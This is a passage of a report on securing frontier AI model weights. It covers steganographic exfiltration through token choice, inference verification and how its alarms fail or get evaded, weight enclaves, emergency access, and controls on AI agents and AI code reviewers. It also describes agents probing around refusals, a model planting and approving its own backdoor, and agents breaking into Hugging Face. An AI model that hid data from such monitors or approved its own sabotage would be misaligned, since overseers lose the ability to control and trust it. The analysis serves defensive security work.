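An attacker who sent the weights out as long strings of digits would be easy to catch. Steganography, hiding a message inside something that looks innocent, is much harder to spot. If the model assigns "big" and "large" almost equal probability as the next word of an answer, the compromised program can write "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. An accomplice posing as a customer receives a sensible answer and reads the bits from its wording.

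The accomplice has to know which words were plausible alternatives at each point. Rinberg and colleagues think a serious attacker could work this out, for example by distilling a small model that imitates the large one on a chosen set of questions. They also consider two simple filters, neither of which would flag "large" in place of "big". One looks for suspicious patterns such as long runs of numbers, and the other looks for text to which a reference model assigns low probability.

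Their alternative is inference verification, which checks that the approved weights produced a model's outputs. The model gives every token a score, and the serving program picks among the high-scoring ones partly at random. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always generates the same sequence. Fixing the model, the question and the seed therefore leaves only one correct token at each position.

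In the common Gumbel-Max method, the program uses the seed to generate an offset for each token, adds it to the model's score and picks the highest total. Here is an invented example:

| Candidate | Model's score | Offset from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | 1.90 | 0.42 | 2.32 |
| big | 2.00 | 0.31 | 2.31 |
| huge | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

A program that follows the procedure must output "large" rather than "big", even though the model gave "big" a higher score.

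Checking works as follows:

1. The server that receives customers' requests logs each question, answer and seed, along with the version of the model.
2. A separate verification server picks some of the logged answers at random and recomputes which token was correct at each position.
3. The security team investigates if the differences are larger than normal.

The verification server processes the question and the finished answer together in one pass, instead of generating the answer word by word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain in throughput at three to five times. The server also uses the answer as sent for context at every position, so one early difference doesn't distort the rest of the comparison.

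A defender doesn't have to check every message for hidden data. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1 percent of messages carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. The attacker must not be able to predict which messages will be sampled, or they will hide the data in the others.

### Why the copies don't match exactly

Honest servers also make "mistakes" in this test, because computers round numbers and the order of the additions changes the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds to 100 both times. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of additions, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the machine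 is processing together.

Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same software ran the same question 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and produced 80 different answers. Specially written software can remove most of this variation on one kind of hardware, but a developer that serves its model on several kinds of chip still has to tolerate some of it.

In the example above, a rounding difference of 0.02 in the score for "big" would put it ahead of "large", so an honest server could send "big" and the verifier would record a mismatch. "Huge" would win only if the error exceeded 1.1, which rounding could hardly explain. The gap between the correct token and the next-highest-scoring token therefore helps show whether a mismatch is innocent, because innocent ones occur mostly where the gap is tiny.

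Despite the rounding, more than 98 percent of tokens in Karvonen and colleagues' tests matched exactly, and where they differed there were usually only two or three candidates. After 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model from a version of it compressed to four bits almost perfectly. Small changes were harder to detect when the verifier had to accept results from different kinds of GPU. In that case, the method couldn't reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of word choice in one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

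Cryptographic proof would avoid the statistics, since the server would send a mathematical proof that it had computed the answer correctly. Generating these proofs is too slow to be practical for now. Karvonen and colleagues quote 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a seven-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about two months.

### How much an attacker could still leak

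Rinberg and colleagues calculate an upper limit on how much data an attacker could hide by any method. At each position, they count the tokens that the verifier would accept as honest. If there is only one, the attacker has no choice and can send nothing, but if there are two, the attacker can send one bit. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, verification left less than 0.5 percent of the original capacity, with a false-positive rate below 1 percent. They estimate that stealing a terabyte would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

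For the service that sends a million tokens per second, the same factor of 200 would lengthen the theft from six days to just over three years, by which time the stolen model might not be worth much.

The bound holds only under several conditions:

- the verification server is honest, although it also holds the weights;
- the logs are complete and nobody can alter them;
- the attacker can't choose the seeds;
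- no data leaves by another route, such as the timing of the answers.

The seeds need particular care because an attacker who could try many of them and keep one that produces the desired words would pass every check, since each answer would be correct for its seed. The verification server is easier to protect than the serving machines. No customers are waiting on it, and it needs to send out little more than a verdict, so it can have a much tighter egress cap.

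Rinberg and colleagues score individual tokens but leave open how a security team should combine the scores into an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, showed that this step can make the scheme fail. Across four models, between 41 and 87 percent of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, so an alarm for every mismatch would go off constantly. They also tested an alarm that went off at the first token Rinberg and colleagues' method would class as "dangerous", meaning both unlikely under the seed and outside the model's eight most probable tokens. Against an attacker who didn't know the seed, this rule caught no attacks and set off an alarm on every honest stream of 250 answers. The attacker had used only tokens among those eight, while rounding in honest answers occasionally produced a token outside them.

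Their own method works like a gambler who bets that the server is cheating. The gambler starts with a stake of 1. After each answer, the stake grows if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and shrinks if it doesn't. Suppose 10 percent of honest answers contain a mismatch with a wide gap, and the gambler always bets twice the stake. Writing *A* = 1 for an answer with such a mismatch and *A* = 0 for one without, the stake is multiplied each time by

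1 + 2 × (*A* − 0.1),

which is 2.8 or 0.8. After ten answers from an honest server, one of them with a mismatch, the stake is about 0.38. If seven of the ten have one, it is about 690.

When the server is honest, the bets never favor the gambler, so the chance of ever turning 1 into 200 is at most 1 in 200. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues raise the alarm when the gambler reaches 200. They allow another 0.5 percent for the chance that they measured the honest rate wrongly, which limits the probability of any false alarm to 1 percent over the whole life of the monitor. Their actual method adjusts the bet size as evidence comes in and tracks seven gap widths at once.

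The method caught every attacker who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm in the tests. Attackers who knew the seed did better, because they could hide bits only where the gap was tiny. The last column below applies their rates to the example model and assumes that every answer from the million-token service carries hidden data:

| Model tested | Hidden bits per token | Attacks caught within 250 answers | Time to leak one terabyte |
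|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% | 14 years |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% | 7 years |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% | 10 years |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% | 8 years |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% | 5 years |

The service would send 250 answers in less than a second, and watching for longer might catch some of the attacks that the tests missed. On the last two models, honest mismatches with wide gaps were more common, which made it easier for the attacker to hide. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suspect this has to do with the design of those models, in which each token passes through only part of the model, but four models are too few to tell.

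Taking years to leak a terabyte is a good result, but at 0.03 bits per token, the 32-byte data key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, or a few dozen answers. Verification, like an egress cap, is therefore weak at protecting small secrets.

The tests used models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the honest mismatch rate depends on the model and the software around it. A developer would have to measure the rate again for a trillion-parameter model and after every significant change to its serving system. The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers, since Keri Warr, an Anthropic employee, co-wrote all three papers. The papers still give enough detail for others to repeat the experiments on public models.

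Verifying that answers came from the model can't help when the answers are genuine. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview with an API key received the model's real output, and people who distill a model also use its real output.

### Anthropic's prototype

Anthropic set a goal of building a prototype of this kind by September 30, 2026. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of earlier security commitments, the company reported on October 19 that it had succeeded. The prototype runs on the systems that serve customers and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights.

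Unlike Rinberg and colleagues, Anthropic said it wanted to detect an attacker who secretly modifies a model after training, either to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve the attacker. Checking outputs against the approved weights is relevant to both threats, because a tampered model and a server that hides data in its answers both produce outputs that differ from those of the approved weights. But the company's account doesn't include detection or false-alarm rates, or any indication of whether the prototype would catch a patient thief who hides a few hundredths of a bit in each token.

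While developing the prototype, Anthropic also began signing all of its internal token traffic. The signatures reveal tampering in transit, but a compromised server that holds a signing key can still sign anything. So far they have revealed one problem, which Anthropic describes as an extremely rare and harmless integrity glitch. This suggests that the system detects even small faults, but the glitch didn't test it against an attacker.

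Anthropic first called the project "provable inference" but renamed it "inference verification" because the old name suggested a narrower method than the company thought necessary.

### Weight enclaves

An egress cap must be enforced at a boundary. In the draft SL5 standard, that boundary is the weight enclave, an isolated network segment that contains only the weights and the systems that must read them. Thiergart and colleagues place it inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. The enclave is used for training, fine-tuning, interpretability work and running the most sensitive models. Everything else, including experiments that AI models run on their own, happens in the larger network.

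Each enclave occupies a single building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Staff must carry any data over the cap on encrypted physical media. Moving the example model to a second enclave over a one-megabit-per-second connection would take 93 days, so staff would in practice use a drive. Because a drive is the obvious way around the cap, the two-person rule for exports matters at least as much for drives as for network transfers.

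The rule would also change how developers train. Buildings that share a training run normally exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the buildings might instead exchange them once a day by courier, but admit that such training may not be feasible. They leave open whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be secure enough against the most capable states.

The design as drafted doesn't cover a public chatbot, because the larger network contains no systems that the public can reach. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company whose most valuable model does AI research internally and never answers outside questions. Such a model might produce little enough output for a tight cap. A public service has to rely on verification instead, with a looser cap as a backup.

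### Does isolation contradict zero trust?

A weight enclave has a strongly defended perimeter. If staff or programs could read the weights just because they were inside it, the enclave would be the arrangement that Kindervag criticized.

In the draft, being inside the enclave is necessary for reading the weights but never sufficient. The rules on signed code and two-person approval still apply there, and the enclave's chips encrypt the data that passes between them. Zero trust allows a system to refuse a request because of its location, but not to trust one for that reason.

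The two approaches also make up for each other's weaknesses. The boundary limits how much an approved program with a hidden flaw can send out after it passes the checks on each request. Those checks limit what malicious data or software can reach if staff carry it inside the boundary.

Isolating a network conflicts with zero trust's need for fresh evidence. A policy engine uses the latest threat reports, lists of revoked certificates and software updates, all of which come from outside. A verifier that relies on a chip maker's online service can't reach it from an isolated network. The developer would have to run its own verifier inside and bring in updates by hand, so the evidence would be older than on a connected network. This is probably a good trade for weights, because a thief who exploits a week-old certificate list still has to get a terabyte past the cap on outbound data.

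Isolation also removes the freedom to work from anywhere, which Google's zero trust system allows. A researcher who needs to use an enclave has to go to a particular building or work through a very narrow connection.

### Anthropic and isolated networks

In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to restrict weights to air-gapped networks, which have no connection to any other network, and described its egress controls as preparation for that. The following February, it listed candidates for its "moonshot" security projects. One was a small mock research environment with simulated isolated networks and strict physical security. Another would have routed all work with models, including research and training, through APIs so that nobody handled the raw weights. In April 2026, the company chose the mock environment, along with the project that became inference verification. It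 planned to finish an inventory of the components it needed, with early estimates of cost and time, by May 15.

On May 5 Anthropic postponed that deadline to September 30 and moved the staff and resources to a broader effort to fix many ordinary security weaknesses. Anthropic (2026) recorded the change on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. It said early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

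Anthropic reported a more positive outcome in October. It had built prototype environments and run real kinds of work in them to measure the loss of productivity, but it did not publish the figures. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun putting them into production, and it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

This is a partial change of mind at most. Anthropic's plan in October was to isolate inference, which is easier than isolating research because the serving program does the same thing all day. It gave no date for moving its researchers onto an isolated network. The doubts it expressed in May also covered a period ending around May 2028, while Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

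The prototype also lacked the physical security that Anthropic had planned to match its isolated networks, because the company put other work first. An air gap stops attackers on the internet, but it doesn't stop someone in the room with the server from walking out with a drive or using the cheap attacks on protected memory, which require physical access. On the same day, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centers to its roadmap, explaining that it was now building more of its own data centers.

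## The cost to research, serving and emergency work

Access controls cost a developer money, but its staff notice the delays most. A researcher waits for someone to approve new code, and an on-call engineer waits for a second person while customers get no answers. Developers have published very few figures on these delays.

### The researcher

Interpretability researchers usually work interactively. They load a model once, type a few lines of code, look at the result and decide what to type next. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues prohibits interactive coding inside weight enclaves, because anyone who can run arbitrary code beside the weights can read them. All code has to pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it enters an enclave.

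Suppose the researcher changes an experiment 30 times a day, and testing and signing each change takes 20 minutes. The waiting alone would add up to ten hours. Preparing many versions and submitting them together works for a planned comparison, but works badly for exploration, where each result determines the next question.

The draft allows code that hasn't had the full human review to run on the larger isolated network around the enclaves, so a researcher can write and debug an experiment there on a less sensitive model and submit only the finished version. This doesn't help when the behavior being studied appears only in the most capable model.

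A signed tool with adjustable settings would recover more of the lost speed. If the researcher can choose the layer, the test question and the activations to change, most of the 30 changes need no new code and therefore no new signature. The settings have to stay simple, though, because settings that can describe any calculation are a programming language and would bring back the interactive coding that the ban removed.

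IFP, a US think tank, suggests a different trade-off in an essay on reaching SL5. Staff would normally reach weights through an API that security engineers have vetted, and would use an air-gapped network for the most flexible access. Researchers could then run unusual code or work from anywhere, but not both at once.

The draft SL5 standard also requires every place from which staff can reach the isolated network, including an ordinary office, to be a hardened room with no wireless devices and, unless safety codes require them, no windows. The custodian escort rule applies in those rooms too. Read literally, the rule means a company must either put most of its researchers through custodian vetting or pay custodians to sit with them.

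Thiergart argued in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalization of US government programs would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" to AI companies. She also thought that government clearances take too long for the industry, and that its engineers would refuse to move to data centers in the desert. The draft addresses the relocation problem by letting offices in cities such as San Francisco connect to distant data centers over encrypted links. The escort rule shows how hard it is to avoid the productivity costs and clearance delays.

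### The on-call engineer and break-glass access

Suppose a faulty update makes the policy engine refuse every request. Machines that already hold the weights in memory keep serving customers, but any machine that restarts can't get the data key. Engineers normally get administrator rights through the same policy engine, so the fault also blocks the people who could repair it.

Break-glass access lets someone bypass normal approval in an emergency, and the company logs and reviews each use afterward. In a discussion of dual authorization that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, NIST advises organizations to consider the risk of requiring two people when public or environmental safety demands an immediate response. An outage at a chatbot company will rarely meet that description. The outage costs money, but that is a poor reason to let one person read the weights, since nobody can take them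 back if they leak.

Fortunately, the engineer hardly ever needs to read them. Most repairs involve restarting a machine, disconnecting it or going back to an earlier version of a program. A company can therefore design its emergency route to restore service without exposing the model, using some combination of these controls:

| Control | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-approved narrow actions | Two people approve a short list of repairs in advance, and the engineer may carry out any of them alone | Covers only faults that someone foresaw |
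| Approver on duty | A second person is available at every hour | Expensive to staff |
| Dual control after the fact | The engineer acts alone and a colleague reviews the action by a deadline | Comes too late to stop a theft |
| Alarm | Every use immediately alerts the security team | Someone has to react in time |

Pre-approved actions suit the most common faults, but each one needs careful limits. For example, an engineer who can roll the serving program back to any earlier version could reintroduce a flaw that the latest version fixed, so the action should cover only versions still on the allow-list.

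Keeping one approver on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time jobs of 40 hours, before allowing for holidays and illness. A company with offices in distant time zones can spread this work over normal working days.

Review after the fact is enough for a restart, which the company can undo, but not for decryption. A company that wants an emergency route to readable weights should therefore still require two people to open it. Alarms are not enough either, because nobody can wake up, read an alert and stop a copy that takes 80 seconds. The system can respond faster by cutting every outgoing connection from the affected machine, except a slow one for the engineer, as soon as emergency access begins. The machine doesn't need the other connections because it isn't serving customers while under repair.

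If a policy engine failure opened an easier path to the weights, a thief would try to cause one. The key broker should therefore refuse requests whenever it can't confirm the policy, even though this prolongs some outages. Emergency credentials also need special care because they have to work when the normal sign-in service is down, which makes them a form of standing access. The company might keep them on hardware keys in a safe that takes two people to open, and replace them after each use.

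In the long run, the greater danger is that staff start using the emergency route for ordinary work. Suppose a normal request takes 30 minutes and an emergency request takes one minute. An engineer with a stalled training run and thousands of idle chips can always give a good reason to call the problem an emergency. After a year, the security team receives alarms every day and the reviewers have read hundreds of similar explanations, so a thief who uses the same route attracts no attention.

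Anthropic may have faced some of this in May 2025, when it was still reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls and wanted to better measure whether staff were clearing them on time. The company didn't say how many there were or whether any gave access to weights, and an exception may be a permanent gap rather than an emergency procedure. But it had just introduced more than 100 new controls, and some exceptions are almost inevitable at that pace.

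A company can watch for drift toward routine use of emergency access by tracking emergency requests as a share of all requests. A rising share probably means that the ordinary route is too slow. After each emergency, the company can fix the cause, add a narrow pre-approved action, or speed up normal approval. Telling engineers to use the emergency route less doesn't address why they use it.

### The serving program

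Suppose a company serves its model from 5,000 machines, and each has to load the weights once a week because of a crash, an update or a change in demand. That is about 30 loads an hour, day and night. If a person spent 15 minutes reviewing each one, that would take 1,250 hours a week, the work of about 31 full-time employees. The company can avoid this work by having software check each load against a rule that two people approved in advance.

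Automatic approval shifts the burden to the systems that do the checking. If a power failure stops all 5,000 machines, they request keys at nearly the same time when power returns. A single key broker that took one second per request would need 83 minutes to serve them all. The company can run several brokers in different places, but each can release the key, so the company has to guard them all equally well. Operators may also be tempted to leave a copy of the data key on every machine so that restarts work without a broker. That would undo most of the protection of attested key release.

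Under a rule that permits thousands of loads a week, one that shouldn't happen could also go unnoticed. The company can compare each key release with a separate list of the machines its operations staff started. If there were 5,001 releases and 5,000 starts, someone should find out where the extra key went.

Updates are harder to speed up than restarts. Suppose an attacker is exploiting a bug in the image library, and the company needs four hours to write, review and approve a fix. During that time, the company must either leave the bug open or shut down the service. It can avoid this choice by including in the approved program a switch that turns off image uploads. One engineer can safely have permission to use the switch, because turning off uploads can't give anyone more access. Customers can't upload images for four hours but still get answers to their other questions.

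Serving repeats the same few operations, so it suits strict controls much better than research does. Plans for the most secure facilities start with serving. RAND designed its SL5 data centers to protect models that have finished training, and IFP recommends government pilot facilities that support inference but not pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

### The cloud partner and the customer

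When a developer's weights are on another company's machines, the developer no longer employs the people who administer those machines. In 2025, Anthropic required outside partners to have security controls equivalent to its own, including audit logs, penetration testing (attempted break-ins by hired experts), protections against insiders, and approval controls for deploying models. A contract can impose these duties, but the developer still needs evidence that the partner carries them out.

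NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out a more technical division of power for customers that run a developer's model on their own site. The model provider supplies the encrypted weights and the conditions for decrypting them. A separate key-release authority enforces those conditions, records releases and, by default, doesn't administer the machines. The platform operator manages the hardware, network and storage, but should never see readable weights or keys. The customer decides who may use the model and what happens to the questions, answers and logs.

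This arrangement differs considerably from one in which a cloud partner runs machines on the developer's behalf, and also from one in which the customer receives readable weights:

| Who controls | Partner serves the model for the developer | Customer hosts encrypted weights | Customer holds readable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decryption keys | Developer, if the partner can't edit the key policy | Key-release authority | Nobody needs a key |
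| Machine administration | Partner | Customer or its supplier | Customer |
| Logs of questions and answers | Developer | Customer | Customer |
| Record of key releases | Developer | Key-release authority | No such record |
| Outgoing data | Developer and partner | Customer | Customer |

In the first arrangement, the developer and the partner can check each other by comparing logs. The developer's log records when the broker released a key, and the partner's log records when a machine started. If no administrator can edit both logs, a theft may show up as an entry in one with no match in the other.

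When the customer hosts the encrypted weights, the developer loses most of its view of how people use the model. It may not see suspicious questions, and it can't reliably suspend a user. The customer also controls outgoing data, so an egress cap no longer protects the weights from the customer. Their protection depends almost entirely on the program and on hardware the customer can physically reach.

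If the developer runs the key-release authority, the customer may need the developer's cooperation every time a machine restarts. A government customer with an isolated network would have to run the authority locally, and its administrators could then try to change the conditions for releasing keys. A third company could run the authority instead, but the developer and the customer would both have to trust it.

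Repairs take longer under either kind of hosting. The hardware protection that keeps administrators from reading memory also stops them from attaching ordinary debugging tools, so a partner's technician who finds a frozen serving program can do little except restart it. The developer has to build diagnostics into the program and make sure they never print weights. The draft SL5 standard requires a custodian to escort the partner's technician when a faulty GPU is replaced and to log everything the technician does.

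Customers also have reasons to distrust the developer. NVIDIA warns that its protections don't stop the application from logging the customer's data. The two sides can agree on signed software, permitted network connections and logging rules without showing each other all their source code. However, NVIDIA says that sensitive deployments may still need a source review or an outside audit.

A customer who can read the weights no longer needs the developer, and can remove the model's safeguards as a thief could. Help Net Security reports a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can also weaken its built-in protections without changing its performance. These customers have to supply the filters and monitoring that the developer would otherwise run, and some may not know this.

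### The AI agent

AI coding agents are now too useful for a developer to keep them out of all sensitive work. The Next Web reported in 2026 that Claude writes a large majority of the code Anthropic adds to its production systems. Anthropic says this makes its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Barring agents from every project connected with weights would lose part of that gain.

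Agents make requests much faster than people can review them. If a researcher runs ten agents and each asks for something every five minutes, the agents make 120 requests an hour. An approver who spends 15 minutes on each can handle four an hour, so the company would need 30 approvers for one researcher. The approvers would stop reading the requests. A person should therefore approve the whole task, with limits on the files, the number of actions and the amount of data, and software should enforce those limits at every step.

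Speed also makes small mistakes in the policy more dangerous. A person whose request fails will probably ask a colleague for help, but an agent can try hundreds of other routes in the time that conversation takes, and may find a mislabeled checkpoint that the rules fail to protect. Repeated refusals are therefore a useful warning sign. After five of them, for example, the system could suspend the agent until a person has reviewed what it was trying to do.

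Agents usually act with rights that someone has delegated to them. If an agent uses a researcher's account, the log can't show which of them opened a file. Giving the agent its own identity, linked to the researcher and the task, solves this problem and lets the company withdraw the agent's rights without locking out the researcher. An agent that starts other agents should be able to pass on only part of its own rights. Otherwise, a narrow task could leave many programs with broad permissions.

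In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IAPS, the policy institute that published *Scaling Securely*, has analyzed the control problems that the incident revealed.

Agents also review code. Anthropic said in 2025 that it used Claude to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files, and to speed up re-review of small updates to changes that people had already approved. It did this to maintain productivity. Anthropic judged that its new rules for code changes did not significantly slow engineering, but it published no measurements to support this. It described Claude as an aid to review and didn't say whether Claude's approval could replace a person's.

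There is a reasonable case for counting an AI reviewer as the second party in two-party control. The reviewer reads every line, is available at night and can't be bribed or kidnapped. Careless human approval is a serious weakness of this control, and the AI may well notice errors that a tired colleague would miss.

NIST's wording excludes an AI model as the second approver, because dual authorization requires two authorized individuals. There are also practical reasons to exclude one. If one model writes the code and a copy of it does the review, the two probably share many blind spots, and a model that deliberately planted a backdoor might approve its own work. Using another company's model reduces this problem, but an engineer who can edit the reviewer's instructions may still be able to control both approvals.

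An attacker with access to the same model as an AI reviewer can also test thousands of versions of a harmful change in private and submit only one that passes. Suppose a human reviewer catches 50 of every 100 harmful changes, an AI reviewer catches 80, and their mistakes are independent. Together they let through 10, while the AI reviewer alone lets through 20 and the person alone lets through 50. Private testing would make the AI reviewer's figure of 80 no longer apply. Thiergart and colleagues warn about code containing hidden inputs that compromise review by language models. An attacker could also get a clean change past a person and put the harmful part in a small later update. Anthropic was using Claude to save time on such updates.

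The safest arrangement lets the AI reviewer block a change but not supply one of the two required approvals, because a mistaken veto delays work while a mistaken approval could lead to the loss of the weights. A company may reasonably accept more risk for routine code unconnected to weights, keys or policy. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists code reviews and weight security among the measures that block harmful actions by the company's own models. A review can't serve that purpose if the model it is meant to stop makes the final decision.

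### Published figures

No developer has published the average delay for a two-party approval or the hours researchers lose, and Anthropic has not released the productivity figures from its isolation prototype.

As a hypothetical example, if 50 researchers each make one request a week, wait 45 minutes and take up 15 minutes of an approver's time, the total is 50 hours a week, equal to 2.5 percent of the researchers' 2,000 working hours. The real loss could be smaller, since people do other things while they wait, or much larger if an interrupted experiment has to start again.

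The best published staffing figure comes from Anthropic, which reported in May 2025 that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security and closely related roles. The company's standard had anticipated 5 to 10 percent. These employees protect customer data, offices and everything else as well as model weights. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, had earlier told VentureBeat that he spent "almost half" his time thinking about protecting the weights file.

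RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls that a company could introduce step by step in six to 12 months, though that period is a design goal rather than a record of how long any developer took. For SL5, IFP expects full-scale, government-owned data centers to cost tens of billions of dollars to build.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to develop new protections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) put the delay at six weeks or more. The work included safeguards against unauthorized hacking, but neither report gives a separate figure for protecting weights, so the delay is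 not a measure of the burden of access controls. It does show that a leading developer will sometimes accept a loss of weeks for safety and security.

Competition makes such losses harder to accept. IFP argues that a company that invests heavily in security falls behind if its rivals don't do the same, while much of the harm from a stolen or sabotaged model would fall on other people. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) cites Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, as saying that stronger protection would require isolated systems and tighter limits on staff access, which could slow model development. Gekker and colleagues list public investment in security measures that companies can't justify commercially as one of their priorities.

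IFP and the task force behind the draft SL5 standard both propose building the capability now and switching it on only when a model warrants it. This postpones most of the disruption to researchers. The task force wants companies to be able to switch within six months of deciding to. A developer that waited until it had trained a dangerous model would have to protect it with weaker controls for up to six months, or leave it encrypted and unused.

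## What standards, laws and developers require, and what outsiders can check

RAND's 2024 report described each security level with a set of benchmarks. In 2026, RAND published a list of controls for SL3 that a developer could adopt one by one, and the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wrote a similar list for SL5 as a draft standard. Neither list is binding. The laws that mention weights are binding but much more general. Most public knowledge of developers' practices comes from the developers themselves.

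### Lists of controls for SL3 and SL5

RAND published *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3* on August 25, 2026. It adapts 262 controls from NIST's catalogue to protect weights against organized cybercrime and insiders, and the controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. The SL5 draft, as updated in June 2026, has 43 controls in ten families, according to Thiergart and colleagues. It also builds on NIST's catalogue, so a company that already follows NIST can see what it would have to add.

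The two totals measure different things. Thiergart and colleagues include only requirements that go beyond existing high-security baselines and take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and specially vetted staff. A company that adopted all 43 controls and nothing else would be far from SL5. The task force plans to map its draft to Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's standard for cloud services that handle information classified up to Secret.

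The lists also cover different things. RAND's list is about the theft of weights. Thiergart and colleagues write for a company that uses its best models for its own AI research, so their list also covers research software, the data that goes into a model and the model's outputs. They want to prevent sabotage as well as theft.

The table sets SL3, as RAND defined the level in 2024, beside the SL5 draft:

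| Matter | SL3 | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | A few monitored systems hold all copies of the weights, and fewer people can reach them | Only minimal, signed software runs in a weight enclave, and staff access has five tiers |
| Dual authorization | Two people approve changes to sensitive code | Two people approve critical operations on the most sensitive models and their keys, and one must be a custodian |
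| Attestation | RAND adds hardware-shielded processing at SL4 | Each AI chip proves its own identity and protects its memory even if an attacker controls the server around it |
| Vetting | A program to detect insider threats | Basic checks for the lowest tier, and interviews with the person and their references for the top two |

Dual authorization is the easiest of these to extend, since a company can apply software it already has to more actions. Attestation and vetting are much harder at SL5, because attestation depends on chips that nobody sells yet and vetting depends on background checks that may need government help. This is why RAND can aim for six to 12 months while the task force aims for 2028 or 2029.

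Thiergart and colleagues apply the idea behind dual authorization to equipment too. Traffic between buildings must pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw or backdoor in one doesn't expose the traffic.

The draft has two gaps that matter for access control. It counts a misaligned AI model as an insider, but the task force has left measures specific to that threat to later versions. It also lets a company's chief security officer or a site security manager accredit the company's secure rooms, whereas US government rules require a government official to accredit a room for classified information. This saves years of waiting but means that the developer judges its own work.

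The security chief of OpenAI, a deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind contributed to the draft. The task force notes that contributors may not endorse everything in it, so their involvement is not evidence that any of their companies has adopted the standard.

### Laws and official codes

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to meet this duty. Signing is voluntary, but the duty applies even to developers that don't sign. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duty in August 2026.

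A signatory has to name the attackers that it aims to withstand, and these must include insiders as well as outsiders without state backing. An appendix lists measures for weights that the developer hasn't released:

- keep a register of every device and location that stores them;
- authorize only the people and software that need them, using multi-factor authentication, and audit that access at least every six months;
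- encrypt them in storage and transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory;
- move toward processing them in attested TEEs;
- check the backgrounds of staff and contractors who could get access;
- arrange independent security reviews and red-teaming, in which hired experts try to break in.

A signatory may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective. This is sensible because the best controls will change, but it lets a developer argue that a weaker control is good enough.

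California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. It applies to those with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection, so a developer could comply by describing modest controls accurately and following them.

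SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would not have to report a theft under this rule if the thief only used the weights to build a competing product.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on July 6, 2026, requires large frontier developers to adopt safeguards that protect weights from theft, tampering and unauthorized access, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It goes a little further than a duty to describe safeguards, although "safeguards" could mean anything from a password to a weight enclave.

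NIST is preparing control overlays for AI, which adapt its control catalogue to particular uses of the technology. It intends them for both AI developers and organizations that use AI. An overlay can set details that the catalogue leaves to each organization. For dual authorization, it could specify which actions need a second approver. The overlays are voluntary, and NIST expects organizations to adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them.

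The US government's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries could have avoided individual licenses if the facilities receiving the weights met security conditions. Data center operators that wanted general approval to receive advanced chips would have had to meet FedRAMP High, the government's strictest baseline for unclassified cloud services, which also draws on NIST's catalogue. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it.

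The government has since applied export controls case by case. According to Kahn's *Fable and Mythos are back* (2026), it had lifted the controls on two Anthropic models by July 2026 but had not created transparent rules for future releases. Developers therefore have little guidance on what security would satisfy the government.

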